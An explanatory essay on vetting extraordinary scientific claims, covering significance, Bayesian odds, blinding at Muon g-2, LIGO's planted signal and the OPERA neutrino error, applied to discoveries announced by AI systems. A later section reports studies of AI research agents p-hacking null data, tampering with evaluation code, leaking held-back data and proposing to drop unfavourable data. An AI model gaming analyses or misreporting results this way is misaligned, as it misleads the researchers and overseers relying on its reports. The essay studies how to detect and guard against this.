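# How human science could vet extraordinary discoveries announced by AI systems

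## What it takes to believe an extraordinary result

An extraordinary claim is a claimed result that well-tested knowledge makes very unlikely, or that would overturn much of that knowledge if true. Scientists have announced, for example, a particle that travels faster than light, a person who reads minds, and a form of life based on arsenic. Most such claims fail, but a few have remade whole fields, so scientists cannot simply ignore them. Vetting covers everything that happens between the announcement of a result and its acceptance or rejection. Other laboratories repeat the experiment, outsiders reanalyze the data, computers check proofs, and experts look for flaws in the argument.

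Until recently only people made extraordinary claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that an internal AI model had produced. The chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, describe that release as the largest demonstration so far of machine checking on claims that nobody has checked by hand. The usual vetting methods were developed for human authors working at human speed, and it is far from clear how many of them will work for results produced by AI.

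### The vocabulary of checking

Statistical error is uncertainty from chance, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A bathroom scale's reading may vary by a few hundred grams from one weighing to the next, but the average of fifty weighings varies much less. Systematic error is a fault in equipment, method or assumptions that shifts every measurement the same way, so more data does not reduce it. If the scale reads two kilos when empty, the average of fifty weighings will vary little but still be about two kilos too high.

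Replication means repeating the experiment and collecting new data to see whether the result recurs, as when a person steps on the same scale again the next day. Independent measurement means measuring the same quantity with different equipment, people and methods, to avoid repeating the errors of the first measurement. When a nurse weighs the person at a clinic, the different reading reveals a fault in the first scale that weighing again on it had missed. Reanalysis means working through the original data again, as when a friend checks the notebook of weighings and notices that one entry is in pounds. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for the strictest form of reanalysis, getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for agreement between studies that each collected their own data.

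Sigma measures how unlikely a result is by chance alone. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads about 50 times, give or take 5, and that 5 is one sigma, so 55 heads is unremarkable. Seventy-five heads is five sigma, the standard particle physicists set for a discovery. Chance produces that many heads or more about once in 3.5 million sets of 100 tosses.

The standard is strict because physicists search for new effects so often. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace it to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, written when physicists hunted for new particles as bumps in graphs. Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma bump occurs by chance about once in 32,000 tries, so every year would bring several four-sigma flukes and hundreds at three sigma. A five-sigma fluke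 would turn up about once in 35 years. People are also poor judges of bumps by eye. One computer program of that period mixed an experimenter's real graph with a hundred simulated ones. Its first user judged two of the simulations significant and dismissed all the other graphs, including the one of his own data.

### Why six sigma may not be enough

The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light in 2011 reached six sigma, and very few physicists believed in them. The disbelief was reasonable, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, explains why. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, sets it out as odds: the odds on a claim after the data equal the odds before the data, multiplied by how much better the claim accounts for the data than its denial does. If the claim is false, the data can still have come about in two ways, by chance or through a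 mistake that nobody has noticed. So, approximately:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(data if true) / [P(chance) + P(hidden mistake)]

Suppose, for example, that the odds on the claim were 1 in a million before the experiment, and the data come in at six sigma, which chance would produce about once in a billion tries. If the claim is true, such data are expected, so P(data if true) is close to 1. If chance were the only other explanation, the odds would now be 1,000 to 1 in favour, and everybody ought to be convinced. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden mistake, the bottom of the fraction becomes 0.01 plus a negligible one billionth. The odds are then about 1 in 10,000, which makes the claim a hundred times more credible than before but still almost certainly false.

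Raising the significance to seven sigma would make almost no difference, because the chance term falls to roughly one in a trillion but the bottom of the fraction is still 0.01. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an extreme example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). In a published telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, which is 25.8 sigma above the 7,420, give or take 77, that chance predicts. Jaynes listed other ways the report could have come about, including record-keeping errors, a small hidden mirror and fraud. He judged each of them likelier than telepathy and concluded that no experiment of this kind could ever persuade him. By his reasoning, a more improbable score was stronger evidence of error or deceit. The experimenter was S. G. Soal. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, Betty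 Markwick later exposed likely manipulation of Soal's data sheets, though in his experiments with a different subject, Basil Shackleton.

A 1 in 100 chance of a hidden mistake is a fair estimate even for careful people. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities and counted how often two measurements of the same thing disagreed by more than five times their combined stated uncertainty. If those uncertainties were right and followed the usual bell curve, that would happen about 6 times in 10 million. It happened in 2.4% of comparisons in particle physics, 2.0% in medicine, and 12% between laboratories that did not know what answer to expect. Either measurement in a disagreeing pair may be wrong, so 1 in 100 per measurement is about right for particle physics and generous elsewhere.

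*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the same difficulty in reports on rare catastrophes. When a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that estimate is conditional on the report's reasoning being sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance of disaster is about one in a million.

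A large effect does add some credibility, because small faults can't explain it. Lyons passes on a test from the physicist Bob Cousins for results where systematic error dominates, which is to calculate how much bigger that error would have to be to reduce the result to five sigma, then ask whether an error of that size is plausible. The margin is often small. If a team has underestimated its systematic error by a factor of two, a five-sigma result of this sort is only 2.5 sigma, and chance would produce it 20,000 times more often than the team thought.

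### What a second result adds

Suppose another team, with its own equipment and its own separate 1 in 100 chance of a mistake, finds the same thing. For the claim to be false, both teams must have made a mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000. The odds that the claim is true therefore rise to about 1 in 100. A third such result would make the odds even, and a fourth would make them 100 to 1 in favour.

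All of this depends on the checks being separate. If the second team borrows the first team's clock, and the clock caused the mistake, the second team's agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 1 in 10,000. A mistake common to two checks is a shared error, and it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Most real cases fall between fully separate checks and checks that share every source of error. Suppose a tenth of the risk of a mistake lies in something that every team relies on. Two agreeing results then give odds of roughly 1 in 1,100, and no number of further results can raise them above 1 in 1,000.

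*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses picking a suspect from a police line-up. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is rigged, by accident or design, so that most witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the court starts from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can make it 95% certain. Past a certain point, each extra witness who agrees lowers the probability of guilt, because honest witnesses make mistakes fairly often and perfect agreement begins to suggest rigging. In physics, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) gives an example of a result that other experiments replicated but that was still wrong.

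The prior is the least certain number in the formula. Nobody measures it, and people with confident priors have been badly wrong. Jaynes recalls that educated Europeans in Laplace's youth dismissed meteorites as ignorant folklore, until stones fell at Laigle in 1803 and French scientists studied the fragments. One standard cannot suit every claim, because priors differ. An effect that accepted theory already predicts might start at odds of 1 in 10, and the six-sigma result above would raise them to 10 to 1 in favour at the first attempt. Lyons suggested a sliding scale, from three sigma for a predicted way of producing top quarks to more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. By the arithmetic here, even eight sigma would not make the neutrino claim believable. Lyons would also rather deal with doubtful systematic errors directly than raise the threshold for every experiment.

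### What checking costs

How soon a separate second result can arrive depends on how much work it takes to get one, which varies enormously. The easiest claims to check come with a certificate, an object delivered with the result that lets others confirm it with far less work than the discovery took. Finding the two prime factors of a very long number may take months of computing, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying. In mathematics, the certificate can be a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of discovery by AI, treats this as the ideal case.

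Certificates are harder to use outside mathematics. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and that turning an informal problem into a formal one can introduce errors. Medvedev and colleagues tried a compromise in which an AI agent proposes assumptions, a scientist accepts or rejects them, and Lean checks what follows from them. On four small problems, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool, the scientist had to read at most 97 lines, while Lean checked proofs of up to 428 lines. The scientist has less to read but must still do the hard part, which is deciding whether the assumptions describe the world.

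Calculations that others can rerun, given the data and the code, come next in order of effort. Rerunning them takes computer time and some patience, and it can change opinion quickly. Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst announced a way of analysing signals that improved on the standard method by orders of magnitude, and colleagues at first took them for charlatans. They gave away the program, doubters tried it on data they chose themselves, and the method won acceptance.

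Laboratory experiments take materials, skill and weeks or months, and a test can pass a bad candidate or miss a good one. A single group can still do a lot. The chemist Omar Yaghi told the 2026 Lindau meeting of Nobel laureates that his students had asked a commercial AI system for suggestions and tested them. Mihai (2026) reports in *AI Is Changing Science* that three rounds over two weeks produced materials three times more crystalline than any in the literature.

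Some measurements can be made at only one facility in the world. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN is the only machine of its kind, so its planners gave it two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, with different designs and separate teams of more than 3,000 physicists each. Symmetry's *Six questions physicists ask when evaluating scientific claims* describes them as checks on each other. Comparing their results is a good way to catch a fault in one detector, but a poor way to catch a fault in the accelerator they share. Bailey describes such a fault in CERN's previous collider. For its first five years, stray current from local electric trains ran through the beam pipe and disturbed the magnets, which affected measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Comparing results between detectors could not have revealed the problem because they all used the same beam.

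The last case is an event that can't be repeated, such as the collision of two black holes. Scientists at the LIGO observatory claimed the discovery of gravitational waves from a single collision because they had examined and ruled out the ways their instrument could have given a false reading. The Virgo observatory in Italy later detected gravitational waves too. Checking a unique event means reviewing the existing records and waiting for another event of the same type.

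### When an AI system makes the announcement

The same formula applies when the claim comes from an AI system, but its terms are harder to estimate. A system that tests ten million patterns overnight will produce, on average, about three five-sigma results by chance alone, so the chance term is no longer negligible unless someone corrects for the number of patterns. Grosso and colleagues warn that one machine-learning search for "anything unusual anywhere" may cover as much as a whole programme of ordinary searches, and that the right correction is still an open problem. Hidden mistakes also accumulate. If each of 500 results has a 1 in 100 chance of containing one, about five will be wrong, and nobody will know which. Asking other AI systems to check the results may not catch these mistakes, because models trained on much the same text can share them. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) denies that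 agreement among AI models amounts to independent verification. That is too strong as a general rule, since some models differ more than others, but anyone who claims that models' errors are independent should have to show it.

The result may also be one that no person understands. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) separates verified findings from understood ones, which members of the research community can explain, defend and contest. Scientists can verify a result without understanding it. At Lindau, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, argued that trust in such a system comes from testing it on data held back from its training, and better still on data that did not exist when it was trained. But hidden mistakes are harder to find without understanding, because a person who knows why a result should hold also knows where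 to look for them.

Outsiders also cannot rerun a system that its owner keeps private, or learn how many attempts failed before the announced success. Openness made AlphaFold easier to check. Heiner Linke, who chairs the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, stressed at the same meeting that its makers had published it for others to inspect and reproduce, trained it on a public database, and produced predictions that anyone could test.

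### The verification bottleneck

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers argued that checking results, rather than finding them, now holds science back. Cornelio and colleagues, who work at Samsung, IBM and Imperial College London, wrote in September 2025 that AI systems produce hypotheses in abundance while experts still check them slowly and by hand. Unless checking gets faster, they argued, the volume of hypotheses may hinder science more than help it. One of them, Cory-Wright, later made the case to a general audience in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. Catalini and colleagues argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while scarce experts and slow feedback push up the cost of checking it. They expect people under that pressure to skip the checking rather than wait for it. Skipping it also raises a question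 of fairness. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) cites Cohn's warning that anyone who releases unverified AI solutions shifts the work of checking onto the rest of the community.

The numbers behind the argument vary in quality. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) projects that the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. This projection is hard to put much weight on because it assumes that output will double as quickly as the length of task an AI agent can complete, while human checking capacity stays flat. The paper also cites a large replication effort published in 2015, in which only 36% of psychology studies held up, so the shortage of checking predates current AI systems.

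Journal figures are firmer. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, experts accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The share fell because invitations more than doubled over those years while the number accepted hardly changed.

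Achim, an economist, also supplies a mechanism, which most of the other arguments lack. Ambitious, polished work used to take a lot of effort, and editors could treat that effort as a rough sign of quality. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a similar point about papers and peer review in general. Once AI makes polished work easy to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. Reviewers in Achim's model volunteer less time when they expect to do less good, so past some point, making research easier can leave science with less verified knowledge than before. This is a theoretical model, and Achim does not show that journals have reached that point. The result also depends on quality being hard to see. When editors in the model can observe quality directly, making research easier never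 reduces verified knowledge and may increase it. A journal whose submissions all came with machine-checkable proofs would come fairly close to meeting that condition.

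## Checks made before a result is announced

A team can test its own result before announcing it, without outside reviewers or a second laboratory. But the team usually knows what answer it hopes for. People search hard for mistakes when a number looks wrong and tend to stop once it looks right, which can bias a result even if nobody cheats. Physicists have developed methods that remove this temptation, and an experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, used one of the strictest.

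### The hidden clock at Fermilab

The muon is a short-lived particle much like the electron but about 200 times heavier. It acts as a tiny spinning magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number called g. In the simplest theory, g is exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and disappear around the muon raise g by about a tenth of a percent, and the Muon g-2 experiment measures this excess. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of new physics. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) recall that an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found such a gap, and that improved calculations later put it at about 3.5 sigma.

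At Fermilab, muons circled inside a ring-shaped magnet 50 feet across, and the direction of each muon's spin turned slightly faster than the muon went round. A decaying muon emits a positron, the electron's antiparticle, and the most energetic positrons appear when the spin points along the muon's path. The number of energetic positrons recorded by detectors around the ring therefore rose and fell about 229,000 times a second. Dividing that frequency by a measure of the magnetic field gives the excess in g.

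A frequency is a number of cycles per second, so changing the clock changes the measured frequency. The electronics in the Muon g-2 detectors took their time from a master clock that should tick 40 million times a second (40 MHz). In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration set it to a slightly different rate. Only they would know the setting while the experiment took data, according to Kiburg, Lyken and colleagues in *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* The team knew only that the rate lay between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, so every frequency it calculated was wrong by the same unknown factor. That range is 50 parts per million wide. The gap physicists were arguing about was roughly 2 parts per million, so the team could not tell from the blinded numbers whether the result favoured new physics. A second clock, with its own hidden setting, let the team confirm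 that the first kept steady time without learning its rate.

Another layer of blinding stopped the analysts from comparing answers early and drifting towards agreement. Five teams worked on the data separately, using four ways of reconstructing the positrons. As Khechadoorian explains in *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, each analyst chose a string of text, which software turned into a secret shift in that analyst's result. Once every team had finished, and reviewers had gone through its methods and estimates of systematic error, all the teams switched to one common shift and compared results. The clock setting was still secret, and the collaboration had to agree unanimously before anyone revealed it.

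Hundreds of physicists learned their first result on a Zoom call in February 2021, as Scientific American reported in *Long-Awaited Muon Measurement Boosts Evidence for New Physics*. In an APS Physics commentary, someone who went through the same procedure at Brookhaven calls the moment "somewhat terrifying", because the team cannot retract or revise its answer afterwards.

Blinding removes bias, but a blind analysis can still contain mistakes. While working on its last and largest set of data, the collaboration found that its published results needed three corrections, one of them for a simple sign error. Together the corrections moved the first result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98. Both shifts were in the same direction and smaller than the stated uncertainty. The team settled all three corrections before unblinding the final data, so nobody could accept or reject one because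 of how it changed the final result. One batch of the final data stood out from the rest. The team looked for a fault, found none and kept the batch. Keeping it shifted the final result by 24 parts per billion.

### How a new prediction changed the meaning of the result

The final result, in June 2025, put the muon's anomaly (half the excess of g over 2) at 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. It agreed with the experiment's earlier results and with Brookhaven's, but the predicted value had changed. The table gives the anomaly in units of 10⁻¹¹. The measured value is averaged over both experiments, and the last column follows from the stated uncertainties.

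| | Value | Uncertainty | Gap from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 | |
| Predicted in 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 | about 5.8 sigma |
| Predicted in 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 | about 0.6 sigma |

The final measurement would have passed the five-sigma standard for a discovery when compared with the 2020 prediction, but it agrees with the 2025 prediction.

The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons, which briefly appear around the muon. In 2020 theorists estimated this effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. A newer collision experiment, CMD-3, then disagreed so strongly with the older ones that Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, judged that the results could not be meaningfully combined. Meanwhile, several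 groups had calculated the effect directly on supercomputers using lattice QCD, a method that divides space and time into a grid. Aliberti and colleagues adopted the average of those calculations, which raised the prediction into agreement with the measurement.

*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026), from one of the lattice groups, says the group's calculation overturned the consensus and completely eliminated the tension. CERN Courier's *Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (2025) more cautiously calls the anomaly "severely undermined, but not yet definitively resolved". The caution seems right, since nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree, and the new prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement. Even so, the physicist Tommaso Dorigo seems to have guessed well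 in 2021, when the gap was 4.2 sigma and he told Scientific American that a theoretical miscalculation was the more likely explanation. The hidden clock protected the measurement from wishful thinking, but it couldn't show whether the prediction was correct, which an extraordinary claim would also have required.

### LIGO's planted signal

Hiding the answer does not show whether a team would recognise a real discovery. In 1969, Joe Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted, but other physicists could not replicate his results. According to Symmetry's *How not to be fooled in physics*, researchers in the field became increasingly cautious over the following decades. By the time LIGO began a new run in 2009, its scientists risked rejecting a true signal as readily as a false one.

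LIGO's solution was the blind injection, in which a few people could add a fake signal to the detectors' data without telling most of the collaboration's roughly 800 researchers. The researchers knew this could happen, but not whether it would. In late 2010 the computers flagged a signal. Hundreds of scientists analysed it for six months and concluded that it looked like a gravitational wave. They wrote a paper setting out the evidence, and more than 400 of them voted on whether to approve it. After the vote, the collaboration opened the envelope that held the answer, and a senior member told them that the signal was fake.

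The team made no mistake in believing the fake signal, because it imitated a real wave and a sound analysis should have accepted it. The exercise tested whether the software would detect a wave and whether several hundred people could agree on what counted as proof. It also led them to develop new tests. It could not measure how often ordinary noise would be mistaken for a wave. LIGO measured that separately by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's, so that no real wave could line up in both, and counting the matches that still occurred.

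A real signal reached the detectors in September 2015. Early on, the scientists had to establish whether somebody had planted this one too, and the people in charge of injections confirmed that nobody had. The collaboration had already been through the rest of the process once. Using its time-shifting method, it found that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in 203,000 years, and it announced the discovery in February 2016.

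### The bump at 750 GeV

A team that asks thousands of questions may get some answers that look remarkable by luck, and neither a hidden answer nor a planted signal helps much with this. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. The more places a search covers, the more likely chance is to produce an impressive bump in one of them. Physicists therefore quote both local significance, which measures how unlikely chance is to produce such a bump at one particular place, and global significance, which measures how unlikely chance is to produce one anywhere in the range of the search. Global significance is therefore always lower.

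In December 2015 the teams running the two big detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both reported more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. A new particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson could have produced them. At ATLAS the local significance, which considers only that energy, was 3.6 sigma, meaning that chance would produce such an excess about one time in 6,300. The global significance, which allows for an excess anywhere in the range searched, was 2.0 sigma, or about one in 44, as though the team had looked in some 140 separate places. (If the particle had a broad spread of masses, the figures were 3.9 and 2.3 sigma.) At CMS the local significance was 2.6 sigma and the global significance was 1.2 sigma, or about one in nine.

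This was weak evidence by the standards of the field, and both collaborations described it cautiously. But the two bumps were at nearly the same energy, which excited people because a search limited to the energy where another detector has already found a bump needs no correction for the look-elsewhere effect. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what the particle might be. In August 2016 ATLAS and CMS presented roughly four times as much new data, and the bump had disappeared.

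The new data could settle the matter because everybody now knew where to look. A real particle would have produced a growing excess at 750 GeV, while a fluke was unlikely to recur there. Even the global figures had probably overstated the evidence, since they corrected for the range of energies in one search but not for the hundreds of other searches the two collaborations were running, which would normally produce several 1 in 44 flukes.

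The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests multiplied by the chance of a fluke in each. At three sigma that chance is about 1 in 740, so 10,000 tests will give about 13 false alarms. At five sigma they will give about 0.003, or one false alarm in every 300 or so such programmes. The AI system imagined earlier runs ten million tests overnight, which give about 3 five-sigma flukes on average and about a 94% chance of at least one. The threshold for each test would have to be about 7.5 sigma to bring the risk of any false alarm back to 1 in 3.5 million. This calculation works only if the tests are independent and someone knows how many there were.

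### AI systems that analyse their own experiments

An AI research agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and decide what to do next from the results. These agents can now take a project from idea to manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. When a single system plans the study, collects the data and analyses them, the division of labour that made blinding work at Fermilab disappears unless somebody restores it.

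Someone outside the system has to hold the hidden answer, and the system must have no way of reading it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misreported numbers in AI-written research, cites evidence that agents tamper with evaluation code or leak held-back data when they get the opportunity, so a secret shift stored on the same computer as the analysis would be poor protection. The Fermilab clock is a better model, because the true frequency was never in the data, so no search through the files could have recovered it. An AI agent is easier to blind than a physicist in one respect, because its operators can erase its memory and start again if it has seen the answer.

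Planted signals are also easier to use with AI. The fake wave at LIGO took up six months of many people's time, but the operators of an agent can give it hundreds of doctored data sets, including some that contain nothing to find. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A result counted as significant if chance would produce one as strong at most 5% of the time, which is the usual standard in social science and far looser than five sigma. A single honest test would have raised a false alarm in about 5% of cases. The agents reported significant results in between 54% and 98% of cases, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the bottom of that range and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst using independent tests would have to run between 15 and 76 of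 them each time and report the best to get such rates.

The request for something compelling certainly encouraged this, and a neutral question might give lower rates. But agents that tried to restrain themselves did not reliably succeed. Some corrected their results for the number of analyses they had considered, which did not solve the problem because they had chosen that set after seeing the data. On real survey data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Other agents behaved better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently when given data from a well-known study of the minimum wage.

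An agent can go wrong even when it isn't looking for a significant result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told them all to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap further. On whether immigration is linked to attitudes to welfare, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two sides still disagreed, though less, when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any such link.

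Reading the finished reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them. Human experts examined a sample of 40, and 31 of those received a pass from most of the experts assigned to them. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the bias came from the agent's choice of which one to report. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone with a view to promote could commission hundreds and publish the one that best supported it.

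Similar behaviour has appeared in commercial work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff compare versions of a product. In several sessions it suggested ways of getting a positive result, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. One user had asked it to look for valid reasons to remove a date. By contrast, when the muon team had an odd batch of data, it looked for a fault and kept the batch after finding none.

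Evidence on whether AI agents report their research honestly is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the complete record of two projects by AI agents and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. To the researchers' surprise, the agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was a similar fault. The study covered only two projects, and an agent writing up its own research faces different pressures from one that a user has asked for a striking result. But the study shows that outsiders can check an agent's honesty when they have a record of every step it took.

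### Keeping count of the attempts

The software that runs an AI agent can automatically record every analysis the agent tries, whereas a human scientist's abandoned analyses mostly leave no trace. Miao and colleagues use such records to calculate an "m-value". They have agents try many reasonable analyses of the same data, and the m-value is the share that would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied this method to the human teams who had studied immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

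Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent after it has finished, give it many partial samples of the data, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, the p-value of the original result doubles, so 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction reduced the false-positive rate to nearly 5%. The method works without a theory of how the agent thinks, but it requires many runs and an agent whose behaviour is stable.

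The replay also covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the result, rewords the request and runs the agent again, the replay misses that selection. A useful log would therefore have to include every run that people started and discarded. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers who study such agents can adjust after seeing early results, including the version of the model, the random seed and the time allowed for thinking. Anyone who uses an agent to do science has the same choices, and preregistration means fixing them in writing beforehand. Someone other than the agent or its owner should also keep the log, for the same reason that outsiders set the clock at Fermilab.

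If no trustworthy log exists, scientists can test the claim on new data instead. Once the claim is fixed, a new sample tests only that claim, so it doesn't matter how many others the system tried first. Physicists ruled out the 750 GeV bump this way, but this check takes as long as the data take to collect.

A statistical result is evidence only because chance would rarely produce it, and how rarely depends on how many tests were run. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of getting at least one "discovery". If that person reports only the success, readers will badly misjudge the evidence. Mathematical proofs do not have this problem, because a proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before it, no matter how many other attempts failed. The number of problems that OpenAI's model attempted,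 for example, matters for judging how capable the model is, but not for deciding whether a particular theorem is true.

The number of attempts matters if the checking is unreliable. Suppose referees miss the flaw in one out of every hundred bad proofs. A mathematician who submits two bad proofs in a career will probably have both rejected, but an AI system that submits a thousand will get about ten accepted.

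## Independent measurement and the faster-than-light neutrinos

Hiding the answer and logging every attempt can keep a team honest, but neither precaution will reveal a fault in the team's equipment, whereas independent measurement can. In the best-known case, physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy announced on 23 September 2011 that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 km away near Geneva, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, nothing can travel faster than light. In December the team found the cause, a badly connected optical fibre. Other experiments settled the question the following June.

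### How to time a neutrino

Neutrinos are extremely light particles that pass through rock almost unimpeded. CERN produced them by firing protons at a graphite target. The collisions created short-lived particles, which decayed into neutrinos while flying down a kilometre-long tunnel. The neutrinos then travelled through the Earth's crust to Gran Sasso, where an underground detector called OPERA detected a tiny fraction of them. Physicists had built OPERA to watch one type of neutrino change into another, and measuring their speed was a side project.

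The distance was relatively easy to measure. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes how surveyors fixed GPS markers at both ends of the motorway tunnel that runs past the laboratory and carried the positions down to the detector. The distance from the beam monitor at CERN to OPERA came to 731,278 metres, give or take 20 cm. Light covers that distance in 2,439,281 nanoseconds, or about 2.4 thousandths of a second.

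Measuring the time was harder, because the start and the finish were in different countries. The team installed identical GPS receivers and atomic clocks at both sites and compared them using signals from the same satellites. The Swiss national measurement institute calibrated the receivers, and its German counterpart checked the link with portable equipment. At Gran Sasso, the time signal travelled from the surface to OPERA's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre, and the team allowed for the 40,996 nanoseconds this took.

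Protons left CERN in pulses lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team therefore recorded the shape of every pulse and added up the shapes of those that had led to a detection. It then shifted the combined curve in time until it best matched the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. The best match put the neutrinos 60.7 nanoseconds ahead of light, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, a six-sigma result. Light travels 18 metres in that time, about 90 times the uncertainty in the distance.

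The analysis was also blind. The team used calibrations from 2006 and left out several known delays, so until the end its answer was a meaningless 1,048.5 nanoseconds. It applied the corrections, which came to 987.8 nanoseconds, only after it had measured every delay. But blinding did not protect against a wrong correction. The team's list of systematic errors allowed 1 nanosecond for the long fibre, where the real error was 73 nanoseconds.

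### The decision to publish

OPERA's members spent months looking for a mistake before they announced anything. They compared neutrinos that arrived by day and by night, in different seasons, in different years and at different energies, and the differences were all within the expected errors. They also ran their analysis on 100 simulated data sets with a known shift, and it recovered the shift correctly. These were sensible tests of the analysis, but most compared one part of the data with another, which can't reveal a delay that affects every neutrino equally.

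Some OPERA members wanted more tests of the equipment before publishing. According to Yale Scientific, one of them, Laura Patrizii, was "almost sure it was wrong". The collaboration voted to publish, and its paper described the neutrinos' early arrival as an anomaly that no known systematic error could explain. OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, declined to interpret the result. In a press release, CERN called for independent measurements and said a change to Einstein's theory was unlikely.

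This was a fair way to present a result that its own authors doubted. Publication brought help, as CERN scheduled special beams and other experiments at Gran Sasso joined in, but it was less useful for finding the fault. The physicist Strassler (2012) points out in *OPERA: What Went Wrong* that outsiders could suggest errors in the statistics or in the treatment of relativity, but could not have guessed that a fibre was not fully screwed in. From September to November the team mostly rechecked its analysis and calculations, the kind of thing outsiders were asking about.

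### Why the rerun gave the same answer

Many critics suspected the long pulses, because sliding one curve over the other would give a biased answer if the neutrinos OPERA caught did not exactly follow the shape of the proton pulse. For two weeks in October and November 2011, CERN instead sent protons in bursts only 3 nanoseconds long, with gaps of 524 nanoseconds between them. The team could now match each neutrino to its own burst without the statistical method. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, so OPERA caught only 20 usable neutrinos, which arrived about 62 nanoseconds early on average.

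CERN announced that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement" and that it ruled out one source of systematic error. The second claim was correct, since the test ruled out a problem with the long pulses. But the new neutrinos went through the same detector, and the same master clock timed them with a signal from the same fibre. The rerun could only expose errors in the parts that had changed, and the fault was elsewhere. In the odds arithmetic of the first section, the test removed one possible hidden mistake and left the rest.

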